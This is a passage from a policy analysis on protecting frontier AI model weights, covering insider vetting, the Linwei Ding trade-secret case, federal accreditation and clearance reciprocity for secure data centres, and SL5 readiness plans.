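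Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders as well as outsiders. The law does not specify background checks, and a company can comply by describing technical controls.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers promise to secure weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, a narrower category than the leaks RAND counted. In April, two senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The companies' answers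 do not appear to be public.

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop insiders. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights. But if a company vets its employees closely and lets suppliers manage their own accounts, attackers have an easier way in through the suppliers.

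### How Linwei Ding took Google's secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files in 2022. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages on Google's AI chips and the software that lets the chips train models together. Lyons told senators in April that Ding went on to build a company with the technology (Macias, 2026).

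Prosecutors said Ding pasted information from Google files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. While still employed by Google, he discussed a senior post at one Chinese technology company and then founded another. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made it look as if he was there when he was in China.

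A check before Ding was hired would probably have found little, because the thefts and the Chinese ventures came about three years later. SenL's continuing duties are more relevant, since SenL-3 would have required him to report foreign contacts and any second job, and SenL-4 would have required him to give notice of his travel. He could have lied about all of it, so the company would also have needed to check his answers against badge records, login locations and public company registrations.

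Technical controls might have stopped the theft earlier. A laptop that prevented uploads to personal accounts would have blocked the method Ding used, whatever his intentions. He took documents rather than model weights, which supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' emphasis on splitting up research knowledge. A company that reserves its strictest vetting for staff who look after model weights could miss an engineer like him.

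### Should the government vet AI staff?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a deadline that passed in early October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but no details of a vetting programme under the memorandum appear to be public.

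The case for government vetting is that governments have information companies cannot get. An AI company might hire an applicant because its own search found nothing, even though an intelligence agency knows that the applicant meets a foreign handler. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or running selected government checks, such as a search for foreign-intelligence links, without granting a clearance. The second option seems better suited to this problem because it would be quicker than a full investigation and would not have to exclude non-citizens.

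The experts behind the agenda ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of the agenda's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services. These conflicts of interest concern auditing and monitoring more than background checks.

The most obvious drawback of vetting is that it could make hiring harder, because so many leading AI researchers come from abroad. If vetting took as long as a clearance, or if researchers came to expect rejection because of their nationality, some would go elsewhere, including to China. Foreign researchers already have some reason to worry. Just Security, citing *The Information*, reports that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but the idea was kept out of a June executive order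 because industry objected.

Even people who want strong security disagree about whether it is worth this disruption. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, experts who stressed security and experts who stressed cost generally agreed that the threat was real and that strict measures were expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the expense. This is a reason to vet a few dozen or a few hundred people thoroughly and use ordinary checks for most employees.

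Privacy is harder to protect once the government is involved. The federal questionnaire asks for sensitive personal details, including some mental health history, and the answers can be stolen, as federal vetting files were in 2015. Those applicants had at least chosen work that involved government secrets, whereas an AI researcher might have to give the same information to keep a private job and have few comparable jobs to choose from at companies that don't require it.

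Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation on access. This would solve Lyons' problem, since nobody would have to show a counterintelligence file to the person it describes. It would also make a mistake very difficult to challenge. If an agency confused Lin's brother with another man of the same name, the company would see only a negative recommendation, and Lin might never learn what she needed to correct.

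People who report wrongdoing would face a similar danger. An executive who wanted to silence a safety researcher could describe the researcher's contact with a journalist or regulator as suspicious and ask for a new review. Federal law forbids retaliation through security clearances, although courts generally will not review the merits of a clearance decision. Private staff under a voluntary partnership might not have even that protection. California protects some AI employees who report serious risks, but a state law may not help much against a federal recommendation whose reasons are secret.

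The strongest version of government vetting would therefore need to let employees appeal to someone outside both the company and the agency that made the recommendation. That person could read the secret file and tell the employee as much as possible. Reports to regulators, Congress or an inspector general should never count as grounds for a review. Nuclear operators already have to give workers a way to challenge a denial of access, so requiring an appeal would not be an unusual burden. NSPM-11 contains no such safeguard, and it expressly creates no rights that a rejected employee could enforce.

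## Agreeing rules among agencies that protect different things

A company can vet its staff and build to a draft standard, but each government customer still has to accept the result. In July 2025 the White House tried to give those customers common rules. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" and put four bodies in charge: the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council (NSC) and NIST, including CAISI.

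The plan does not say which of the four has the final word, and it sets no deadline. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* describes the Pentagon as the leader of this work, but notes that the plan recommends actions rather than ordering them.

The recommendation covers data centres for military and intelligence use. A separate recommendation on helping AI companies protect their innovations goes to a different group, which includes the Department of Homeland Security but not the NSC. A site that holds classified reports and a company's own models falls under both recommendations. Neither names the Energy Department, which runs some of the country's largest supercomputers and grants its own clearances.

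NIST and CAISI have published the most since then. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) criticised the lack of standards, and the draft NIST published a month later only lays the groundwork for them. The Defense Department helped to organise NIST's workshop but appears to have published no part of the security framework that Congress ordered. The NSA, which belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, has issued plenty of advice on AI, but apparently not the guidance on theft and sabotage that Congress ordered. The NSC seems to have published nothing on data-centre standards, though it does most of its work in private.

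The act that Congress passed in December 2025 set no deadline for the NSA and left it free to decide whether to work with other agencies. A stricter 2025 bill would have required the NSA to study weak spots in advanced AI data centres, publish an unclassified guide and submit a final report within 270 days, according to congress.wiki (2025), an unofficial legislation site. If the act had kept that deadline, the report would have been due in mid-September 2026.

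### Who can approve what

No single agency can approve a high-security AI data centre for every government customer. Six bodies have a say over some part of it.

| Body | What it mainly protects | What it can require | How it usually works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA | Classified information held by companies | Cleared companies must follow the industrial security rules or risk losing their clearances | Inspects and oversees each company |
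| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence kept in SCIFs | No SCIF can open without an agency's accreditation | Apply uniform building rules, room by room |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons information | Workers need its Q or L clearance | Makes its own access decisions |
| NSA | National security systems and defence contractors | Security measures for national security systems | Uses intelligence on attackers; publishes some advice and classifies the rest |
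| NIST | Unclassified federal systems | Minimum standards for federal agencies, but nothing for private companies | Publishes drafts and invites comments |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Civilian infrastructure | Very little from private owners | Offers advice and free services |

The head of each intelligence agency has the power to accredit SCIFs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) allows the head to delegate this power to one named official, who can let others decide on particular SCIFs but remains responsible for all of them. A different official must handle waivers. A builder therefore deals with its sponsor's accrediting official, and has no central office to turn to if that official is slow or unusually strict.

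The Energy Department's Q and L clearances rest on the same background investigations as Top Secret and Secret. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) explains that under the new investigative standards, the middle level of investigation supports either Secret or L access, while the most thorough one supports access to Top Secret, Q or the intelligence kept in SCIFs. The clearances are separate because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets separate rules for protecting nuclear information.

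NIST's draft is the furthest along, but it does not bind any of the likely customers for a classified site. Guo and Tomlinson note that the law exempts national security systems from NIST's standards unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve.

This exception has a practical reason. NIST invites comments from anyone and may have to release them under freedom of information law. An intelligence official who knows of a secret method for attacking cooling controls cannot describe it in a public comment. If NIST's guidelines were automatically binding, that official might have to follow a rule whose drafters did not know about the attack.

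Approval is common in practice. CNSSI 1253, for instance, builds on NIST's catalogue. ODNI's *ICD 503* (2017), the intelligence community's policy on computer security, implements a January 2007 agreement among NIST, the Office of Management and Budget, and the chief information officers of the intelligence community and the Defense Department. The parties wanted common standards, and accreditation decisions that other agencies would accept.

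Congress has also told the Defense Department to draw on NIST's publications, as far as feasible, for its AI security framework. NIST's work could therefore become part of defence contracts without NIST gaining any new power. But first NIST would have to turn its draft into guidelines, the department would have to adopt them, and contracting officers would have to write them into agreements.

### Accepting another agency's clearances

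Reciprocity is meant to spare agencies from repeating one another's work. For clearances, an executive order generally requires them to accept another authorised agency's completed investigations and decisions. A 2018 directive, SEAD 7, sets out the exceptions. For example, an agency may refuse if it has relevant new information about the person or if the last investigation is more than seven years old. ODNI's *Reciprocity of Personnel Security Clearance and Access Determinations* (2022) aligned the intelligence agencies' policy with the directive. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes.

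The seven-year exception may become a problem because, with periodic reinvestigations largely gone, more cleared workers will have an old investigation and years of clean automated checks. ODNI has told GAO it plans to review whether SEAD 7 needs to change to fit the vetting reforms.

Nobody knows how often reciprocity works, because the data are poor. GAO asked ODNI for its fiscal 2019 figures and received data from 16 agencies. Ten months later, ODNI found that 43 had reported. It had planned to collect data from more than 115 agencies, got some from about 90, and could not explain the difference. DCSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not reported the cases in which they found someone ineligible for reciprocity, which are the cases an overseer would most want to see.

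The intelligence community's inspector general had found similar gaps in 2021. The CIA, for example, had sent in figures for contractors but not for its own employees.

GAO also surveyed 31 agencies about what slows them down. Seventeen said they did not quickly accept clearances because they distrusted other agencies' investigations (Government Executive, 2024). One agency objected that some others grant access to compartmented intelligence without a polygraph result of "no significant response". Twenty-eight said the computer records they needed were sometimes incomplete.

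Those records are spread over three systems: one for the Defense Department, one for most civilian agencies, and one, called Scattered Castles, for the intelligence community. Some agencies have trouble using Scattered Castles because they lack access to a secure room (a SCIF), so they may struggle to confirm a person's clearance. GAO recommended that ODNI help them get access, but ODNI answered that this would be "untenable and perhaps impossible" because an accrediting official has to authorise outsiders to use each SCIF.

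ODNI and the agencies disagree about how the process works. ODNI said in 2024 that agencies should not need to contact each other about reciprocity, but 30 of the 31 told GAO that they regularly did. GAO listed all six of its recommendations to ODNI as still open in December 2025. They include a plan to deal with the distrust and a way to tell contractors when a case is delayed. ODNI called telling contractors about delays too burdensome, although officials at two agencies said they were already doing it.

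### Accepting another agency's SCIF

If an intelligence agency accredits a SCIF without any waivers, every other intelligence agency must accept it. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) sets out how this works. ODNI revised the document in 2022, so a prospective tenant should check the details below against the current text. A summary by the security company Adamo Security, *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, says that accreditations now carry an expiry date where applicable.

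A tenant that accepts the accreditation still needs a co-use agreement, which accrediting officials on both sides, or their representatives, must sign. A contractor working in its own SCIF needs a separate agreement for each contract or proposal. If the tenant wants to use the host's computers as well as its room, the official who authorised those computers must also approve. The tenant normally pays for any changes it needs, and the host keeps control of security.

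Once a SCIF has a waiver, other agencies no longer have to accept it automatically, and the accrediting official has to recommend whether they should be able to use it. This is sensible when the waiver allows a weak door. But exceeding the standard also requires a waiver, so other agencies can refuse a SCIF whose walls are stronger than required. An agency head can also exempt a SCIF from sharing in exceptional circumstances.

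High-security AI data centres are especially likely to run into this. A builder may be able to avoid the waiver by putting the extra protection in the racks instead of the walls and treating it as part of the computer system. The accrediting official would have to agree, so it would make sense to ask before ordering the shielding.

There is much less evidence on how well sharing works for SCIFs than for clearances. No public audit of it seems to exist, and a 2024 GAO report on SCIFs dealt with access for disabled people. AFCEA, an association for the defence and intelligence technology industry, has complained that agencies behave as if they own SCIFs that contractors have paid for, and make other agencies ask special permission to use them. The industry would save money if sharing were easier, but the complaint fits the paperwork that ODNI requires.

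### Is culture to blame?

People often attribute friction between agencies to their different security cultures. The term is useful only if it refers to something an outsider can observe, such as whether an agency publishes its rules, whether it follows fixed requirements or judges each risk separately, and whom it blames for a breach.

The NSA can issue its AI guidance in classified form, while NIST's drafts are free to download, but this difference is easy to exaggerate. Of the ten items that NSA (2026) posted on its news page between 8 September and 4 November, seven were security warnings, measures or guidance, and four of those were joint releases with other agencies. In one, the October release on AI agents, the NSA joined NIST's centre and CISA in recommending ten practices for handling incidents. The agencies can evidently write advice together, which is easier than sharing a building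 because no agency has to rely on another's inspection.

A single agency can use both fixed rules and risk judgements. The intelligence community applies uniform construction rules to its rooms, but ICD 503 calls for a broader risk management process for its computers. An AI data hall is both a room and a computer, so one official could check the walls against a rulebook while another in the same agency weighs the risks of the cluster inside. The two might disagree about a coolant pipe that runs through the wall to the cluster.

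Fear of blame may matter more than an agency's culture. If an accrediting official accepts another agency's inspection and a spy's device is later found in the wall, she will have to explain why nobody looked again. If she insists on a second inspection, the tenant or contractor bears most of the cost and delay. An official in any agency would feel this pressure. This is an inference from how the rules assign responsibility, and no study appears to have measured the effect.

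In GAO's survey, more agencies reported incomplete records than distrust, which suggests that culture is not the main cause. The 31 agencies were not a representative sample, however, and the numbers do not show which problem caused longer delays. The two problems also overlap, since an official who receives an incomplete file has good reason to distrust it. Even the complaint about polygraphs concerns a real difference in requirements.

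Some of the barriers are legal, financial or technical and have little to do with attitudes. Energy Department officials have to apply the Atomic Energy Act however much they trust the Army. The new vetting system should improve the records, but it is delayed, and ODNI officials told GAO that intelligence agencies do not plan to use it because of security and technical problems.

Culture probably slows things down, mostly where officials hesitate even though the law already requires acceptance. But better records and clearer responsibility would be easier to achieve than a change of attitude, and might also reduce distrust.

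### One site with three tenants

Suppose Tarn, the data-centre operator from the earlier examples, builds a new hall. An intelligence agency sponsors it, accredits it as a SCIF without waivers, and moves in first. An Army intelligence unit and a nuclear weapons laboratory then ask to run their own models there.

Companies are already planning for customers like these. *Leidos, CoreWeave Team Up on Secure AI for National Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Leidos and the AI cloud company CoreWeave have partnered to serve both intelligence and defence missions.

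The table shows what the second and third tenants could probably reuse.

| What Tarn already has | Army intelligence unit | Nuclear weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Carries over if the level is high enough | Should mostly carry over, though the Energy Department may want its own look at Tarn's foreign investor |
| Background investigations of technicians | Carry over, unless an exception applies | Carry over, because the same investigation supports a Q clearance |
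| Decisions to give technicians access | The unit accepts the clearance, then briefs them on its own programmes | The Energy Department decides on each Q clearance |
| SCIF accreditation | The unit must accept it | The department can treat it as evidence, but still has to approve the hall for nuclear information |
| The first tenant's right to use the hall | Needs a new co-use agreement | Needs a new agreement |
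| Authorisation of the first tenant's computers | Needs approval to share them, or a separate authorisation for its own | Same as for the Army unit |

The Army unit gets the easier path because it belongs to the intelligence community and is therefore covered by the SCIF sharing rule. The rule would not cover an ordinary Army supply command. The laboratory's position would also improve if its request concerned intelligence instead of weapons data and came through the Energy Department's intelligence office, which is part of the community.

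The Secret clearance that Lin, the cooling technician, obtained for Tarn's earlier hall is not enough. She needs the most thorough investigation, but only once. If Tarn has 60 technicians who serve all three tenants, they need 60 investigations and up to 180 access decisions. Without reciprocity, they could need 180 investigations. The intelligence agency might also require a polygraph, which the others may not.

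Tarn then has to keep each tenant's secrets from the others. When people in a shared SCIF do not all have access to the same programmes, the host and tenant must control what each person can reach, see and overhear. Suppose a coolant leak starts under the laboratory's racks on a night when the only technician on duty has no Q clearance. Tarn needs a Q-cleared escort, or a valve that someone can close from outside the laboratory's area. Installing the valve during construction would be much cheaper.

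Sharing the computers would save the most money, since the accelerators probably cost far more than the room, but it is also the hardest thing to approve. Each tenant's officials would have to believe that no data left in an accelerator's memory could reach the next user, and existing rules contain no agreed test for this. The three tenants may agree to share Tarn's walls, power and cooling but insist on separate clusters.

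The approvals may not last, either. ODNI's standard requires re-accreditation under the latest rules after a major modification, which could well include replacing a hall's racks and coolant pipes for a new generation of chips. The Army unit would then depend on an inspection that another agency schedules, and the laboratory might need to review the changes itself. Tarn should ask all three to agree in advance which upgrades need a new approval.

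### One accreditor, or a referee in the White House

A single accrediting authority would remove much of this repetition. The NSA is an obvious candidate because its *Super Intelligence Security Center* already aims to use the agency's knowledge of attackers to secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. Defense One (2026) reports that the NSA is also taking a central role in evaluating advanced models, after months of debate among officials over how involved the intelligence community should be.

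The NSA would need new powers, though. Congress would probably have to change the law before the agency could approve a room for nuclear weapons information on the Energy Department's behalf. A private hall that holds only a company's unclassified models isn't a national security system, so the NSA could advise the owner but not accredit the hall. The agency would also need enough inspectors to avoid delaying builders across the country.

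Formal authority may not be enough. The Director of National Intelligence already has the final say in disputes over clearance reciprocity, but without reliable data the Director's office cannot tell which agencies are refusing clearances they should accept.

A more modest version would have one lead accreditor for each shared site. Before construction, the likely tenants would list in writing which of the lead's inspections they would accept and what they would still check themselves. This would extend the intelligence community's host-and-tenant system to the Energy Department and the rest of the Defense Department. It could probably start without a new law, because each agency would still make its own final decision.

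Someone would still have to make the agencies negotiate. The White House could do this through the NSC, which the Action Plan already names. It could follow the model of the Performance Accountability Council, which has a chair from the Office of Management and Budget and three other principal members with defined duties. The council's deadlines for vetting reform have slipped badly, but outsiders can track the delays through its progress reports. They can't do the same for the data-centre standards because that work has no public timetable.

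The NSC could set such a timetable and settle arguments over who goes first. But it could not inspect construction work, and its interest might fade after a crisis elsewhere or a change of president. Any agreement it brokers should therefore go into the agencies' own directives, as the 2007 agreement on computer accreditation did.

### Making data centres critical infrastructure

Two 2026 proposals would give CISA the leading role in protecting AI infrastructure. The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and the American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth. The president could add them by amending NSM-22, the memorandum that lists the sectors. Under its proposal, the new sector would include only the largest and most strategic sites.

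Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants a much wider AI sector that would include models, weights and chips as well as data centres (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). A co-author of the proposal told Johnson that CISA was the best choice to manage it because the agency already manages eight sectors and is used to working across the government.

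Designation would give owners help, often free, including incident response, security software and intelligence on current threats. It would also give them a lead agency to call during an attack. At present a data centre may fall under several sectors, each with its own agency, while separate bodies oversee its water and electricity supplies. The American Security Project proposes bringing these agencies together to map how data centres, water and electricity systems depend on each other and to run joint test attacks.

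A recognised sector can gain its own risk assessment, as the electricity industry has. In January 2026 the industry's reliability body gave insider threats the highest score in its assessment of risks to the grid. Nobody produces an equivalent rating for AI data centres. The project points out that owners rarely report physical intrusions, because no rule obliges them to, so a rating would have little data behind it. It proposes that large AI data centres come under the incident-reporting rules that CISA is preparing for critical infrastructure.

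None of this would clear a technician or accredit a SCIF, so Tarn's three tenants would still need every approval in the table. Designation would do more for the private hall next door, which has no government customer and so no agency responsible for it. Most of that help would be voluntary, though, unless the government also set minimum requirements, as the American Security Project recommends.

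Designation could also start a new argument among agencies. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would cause a turf war. He also noted that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status. Adding CISA to the agencies already involved might make coordination harder at first, especially at sites that hold both private and classified systems.

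### Why several authorities may be safer

The agencies' rules differ partly because they protect different things, and not only out of bureaucratic habit. An intelligence agency may worry most about exposing a source, the Energy Department about leaking a weapon design, and the Army about losing a system during a war. A data hall could therefore be good enough for one agency but not for another. If a single authority set one level of protection for everyone, it would either make the Army pay for protection it does not need or leave the Energy Department with too little.

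Having several authorities also limits the damage from one bad inspection. If there is only one accreditor, and its inspector misses a gap in the shielding or works for a foreign intelligence service, every tenant relies on that inspection. A second agency might find the gap, and a spy who has learned how one agency inspects a building would still have to get past the other. The separate bodies also do work that would be hard to combine. NIST can take comments from a pump manufacturer with no cleared staff, while the NSA can use intelligence that the manufacturer will never see.

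But repeating a check adds much less safety when the evidence is the same. If two adjudicators read the same file on Lin, both will probably miss the same hidden payment, whereas a polygraph or a new interview might reveal something new. Likewise, a second official who rereads the first inspector's checklist will not find a device in the wall, but a second search might.

Agencies could therefore share their evidence but still make their own decisions. The Energy Department could accept the intelligence agency's shielding measurements and construction records, and run its own search of the few racks that will hold weapons data. Its official would still be responsible for the decision, but would have more to rely on than another agency's signature. For this to work, Tarn would have to keep its construction photographs, test results and delivery records in a form that all three tenants are cleared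 to read.

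## What to build first while standards and clearances are unfinished

An owner planning a high-security AI data centre in late 2026 can wait for final rules, build an ordinary commercial site and upgrade it later, or pay now for protection that might have to change under a later standard.

Waiting for finished standards could take years, because the Defense Department's AI security framework has no deadline and NIST's draft is only a preliminary step towards guidelines. Building to ordinary commercial standards is faster, and an owner can add guards, cameras, access rules and security software to a working site fairly easily. Changing the building itself is much harder, because crews would have to open walls and fit shielding beside running machines unless the owner emptied the hall first.

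The owner also can't go back and supervise the original crews, and searching the finished building is a poor substitute, as it was at the Moscow embassy.

It therefore makes sense to pay early for the features that are hardest to add later, even on a site that will open as an ordinary data centre.

| Item | Why it is hard to add later | What the owner can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Site layout | A finished campus has little room to move its fence or separate its plant rooms | Buy enough land to keep the hall far from the fence, and plan separate routes for power and cooling |
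| Enclosure | Closing gaps can mean stripping finished walls and ceilings | Run walls from floor slab to ceiling slab, and supervise and record the work |
| Shielding | Shielded racks need space and special coolant connections | Leave the space, floor strength and pipework for them |
| Chip security features | Makers have to include them before they fix the design | Tell chip makers what the site will need, and put it in purchase contracts |
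| Vetted workforce | Clearances take months, and good candidates are scarce | Decide which jobs are sensitive, and find sponsors for any classified work |

Much of the rest can wait until shortly before the site needs it, including the bandwidth cap, the list of approved software, the tools for screening data and most staff procedures. The accelerators can also come late, which lets the owner buy newer ones with better security.

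### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force wants frontier AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues add that a company should be able to turn the protection on within six months of deciding to. It would prepare the slow parts in advance but keep working normally until its models became valuable or dangerous enough to justify the restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. The task force expects companies to need SL5 most once AI has that ability.

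Much of the preparation can't be done within the six-month limit. Contractors wait eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance, and accrediting a SCIF takes at least a year, so a company that relied on either would need it in place before making the decision. A private site would still need a suitable building, secure chips and enough vetted staff by then. The company could then use the six months to move the models into their enclaves, cut outside connections and get researchers used to the new rules.

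A company would be wise to rehearse working on an isolated network before an emergency. Engineers who have never worked on one are likely to find that some of their everyday tools depend on the internet.

### Nevo's three stages

Nevo's 2025 proposal also aims to keep SL5 an option, but it gives the government a much larger role. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate a national effort lasting two to three years.

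The first step would be a feasibility study by CAISI and the Departments of Defense and Energy. They would look for existing government or commercial buildings that could be upgraded, write detailed construction requirements, and work out the legal powers and operating arrangements the sites would need.

The Defense or Energy Department would then fund or build small pilot sites. These would run finished models but would not do pretraining, the long first stage of training. Engineers would use the pilots to test security technology, train staff and solve design problems. The sites would also do work for government customers and, in an emergency, house models found after training to need the strongest protection.

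Construction of full-scale sites would begin only after the pilots succeeded. Either department would lead it, together with the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce. The government would own these sites and run them in partnership with industry, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories. AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and specialist builders would take part.

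Nevo's plan also covers measures beyond the data centre itself. The government would help chip makers adopt its anti-tamper technology, map the hardware supply chain, and develop better ways of checking software. CISA and DCSA would design screening for AI staff, possibly with exceptions to employment law like those for the nuclear industry. Every quarter, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and real insiders' credentials. These tests would fill a large gap, because the current drafts mostly let an assessor check whether protections exist, but not whether they would stop an attack by a state.

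Starting with pilots is sensible because mistakes at a small site cost far less than at one worth tens of billions. But a pilot that only runs models cannot test the hardest part of SL5, which is protecting a cluster while researchers keep changing its software. The emergency shelter is also limited, because a model trained at an ordinary site may already have been stolen or altered by the time it arrives.

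RAND published an architecture for this kind of pilot in August 2026. Its proposed SL5 sites would run trained models behind data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, and use mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges owners to begin detailed design and prototyping. A working prototype would best test RAND's view that proven technology is enough.

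### Have any federal sites adopted these measures?

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public sign of Nevo's feasibility study or of a government pilot built to SL5. The government is offering plenty of land for data centres, but no project on that land appears to have publicly committed to SL5 or anything similar. Lease terms and security plans are often private, so some sites may be better protected than the public record shows.

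The Air Force's plans are the clearest example of putting data centres on military land without military-grade vetting. The Air Force offered land at five bases for privately owned data centres that would mainly serve commercial customers. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, it will try to "move the fence" so that construction workers and operators can reach the site without passing through base security. If that proves impossible, they will have to meet the base's requirements. Miller has since reported in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* that no developer will bid for the land at one of the five bases, Arnold in Tennessee.

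The Army asked for somewhat more when it sought developers for four bases early in 2026. Bidders had to submit a plan for dealing with cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. This requirement lets each developer propose its own level of protection. In March, the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the data-centre company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army secretary in May that residents were worried about several aspects of the Fort Bliss project, including its security implications.

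In November, the Army offered 25-year leases at nine bases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. It will reject plans for a data centre without a power plant (Cook, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, 2026). Developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, 2026). A reliable power supply would help a site survive some kinds of sabotage, but would not protect model weights from theft.

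The Energy Department's projects are at different stages:

- **Paducah, Kentucky:** A developer plans a $100 billion campus on a former uranium enrichment site, according to Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*.
- **Savannah River, South Carolina:** The department's nuclear weapons agency has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for an AI data centre with two gigawatts of its own power, as World Nuclear News reports in *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
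- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee:** The department has turned away the private proposals it asked for and shifted its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

These sites have features that suit a secure data centre, such as large areas of land and, in some cases, guards nearby. Whether they could later reach SL5 depends on choices developers are making now about layout, walls and chips.

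### Designs that need fewer trusted people

A site's design can greatly reduce the number of people who need deep vetting. The Paducah campus will need about 8,000 construction workers but only 600 permanent staff, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). If a similar site were designed so that only one in ten permanent staff had to enter a protected zone, it could give its strictest vetting to 60 of them instead of all 600.

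**A small protected zone** achieves this by keeping offices, customer services and most machinery outside. But the SL5 draft's escort rule applies wherever staff can reach the protected network, not only in the enclaves that hold the weights, so shrinking the enclaves reduces the number of escorts only slightly if hundreds of researchers still use the wider network. The zone still depends on power and cooling from outside, so the owner must either provide separate backup supplies or vet the people who control the shared ones.

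**Remote or automated maintenance** keeps outside engineers away from the machines. Cooling equipment could send its readings to the manufacturer through a data diode, so an engineer there could diagnose a fault but not send commands back. The cooling controls would have to be on a separate network, because the SL5 draft allows no outside connection to the protected one. A spy might still be able to work out from the readings when a large training run begins. Someone on site also has to make the repair, and may follow bad advice.

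Operators can install spare machines, switch off the ones that fail, and send in a supervised crew once a week. This costs more in hardware but means fewer visits. It is also simpler than using robots to replace failed parts, because the people who program and repair the robots would need vetting.

**Hardware that encrypts data in use** should let a technician handle a server without being able to read the model on it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked this fourth among AI security priorities by importance, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. Current products are not good enough to replace vetting at SL5. The chip has to decrypt the data to calculate with it, so a skilled attacker with physical access can target the decrypted data, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs do not try to stop such attacks. Encryption also does not prevent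 a technician from cutting the power. Instead of trusting the technician not to read the model, the owner has to trust the chip maker and whoever controls the keys for approving its software.

**Two-person approval** limits what any one person with access can do, although it does not reduce the number of people with access. The SL5 draft requires at least one weight custodian to take part in approving operations on the weights. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between two people.

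The main weakness of two-person approval is collusion. Suppose two of a company's 50 custodians work for a foreign intelligence service. If they can choose who approves their requests, they can approve each other's. If the system picks the second person at random, a corrupt custodian has only a 1 in 49 chance of being paired with the other, and each failed attempt gives an honest colleague a chance to notice. Random selection does not help if the honest colleague approves requests without reading them, or if a harmful command is missing from the list of commands that need approval. Two-person approval can also slow the response to a fire or coolant leak, so the rules need an exception for emergencies, which an insider might try to exploit.

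These designs work best together. A small zone with encrypted hardware and few visits might need only a few dozen highly trusted people, but it would still need someone to control the construction crews.

### Company, workers and building on one timeline

Suppose Tarn, the data-centre operator from the earlier examples, has no facility clearance and wants to build a hall for Top Secret intelligence. It has found a sponsor and hired a cooling firm that is also new to classified work.

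In this example, approving each company takes about ten months. The forms take a month and a half, and the managers' Top Secret clearances then take an average of eight months. Each firm's technicians apply for clearance once their employer is approved and wait another eight months. The cooling firm applies only after Tarn is approved.

The Army's projects give a rough guide to construction time. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) projects first operations at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027 and at Dugway in fiscal 2029. Those fiscal years end 18 and 42 months after the companies' selection in March 2026. The example uses 18 months, including design and approval of the construction security plan. This is optimistic for a SCIF, since the Army's dates are targets for commercial sites.

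The accrediting official might begin the detailed review when the hall is finished and take 12 months, the low end of Stolley and colleagues' estimate. Or the official might inspect the hall throughout construction and need only another three months at the end. The three months is an assumption, not a published figure.

| Step | Review after construction | Review during construction |
|---|---|---|
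| Tarn's facility clearance | Months 0–10 | Months 0–10 |
| Tarn's technicians | Months 10–18 | Months 10–18 |
| Cooling firm's facility clearance | Months 10–20 | Months 10–20 |
| Cooling firm's technicians | Months 20–28 | Months 20–28 |
| Construction | Months 0–18 | Months 0–18 |
| Remaining accreditation work | Months 18–30 | Months 18–21 |
| **Hall ready** | **Month 30** | **Month 28** |
| **Step that sets the date** | **Accreditation** | **Clearing the cooling firm's technicians** |

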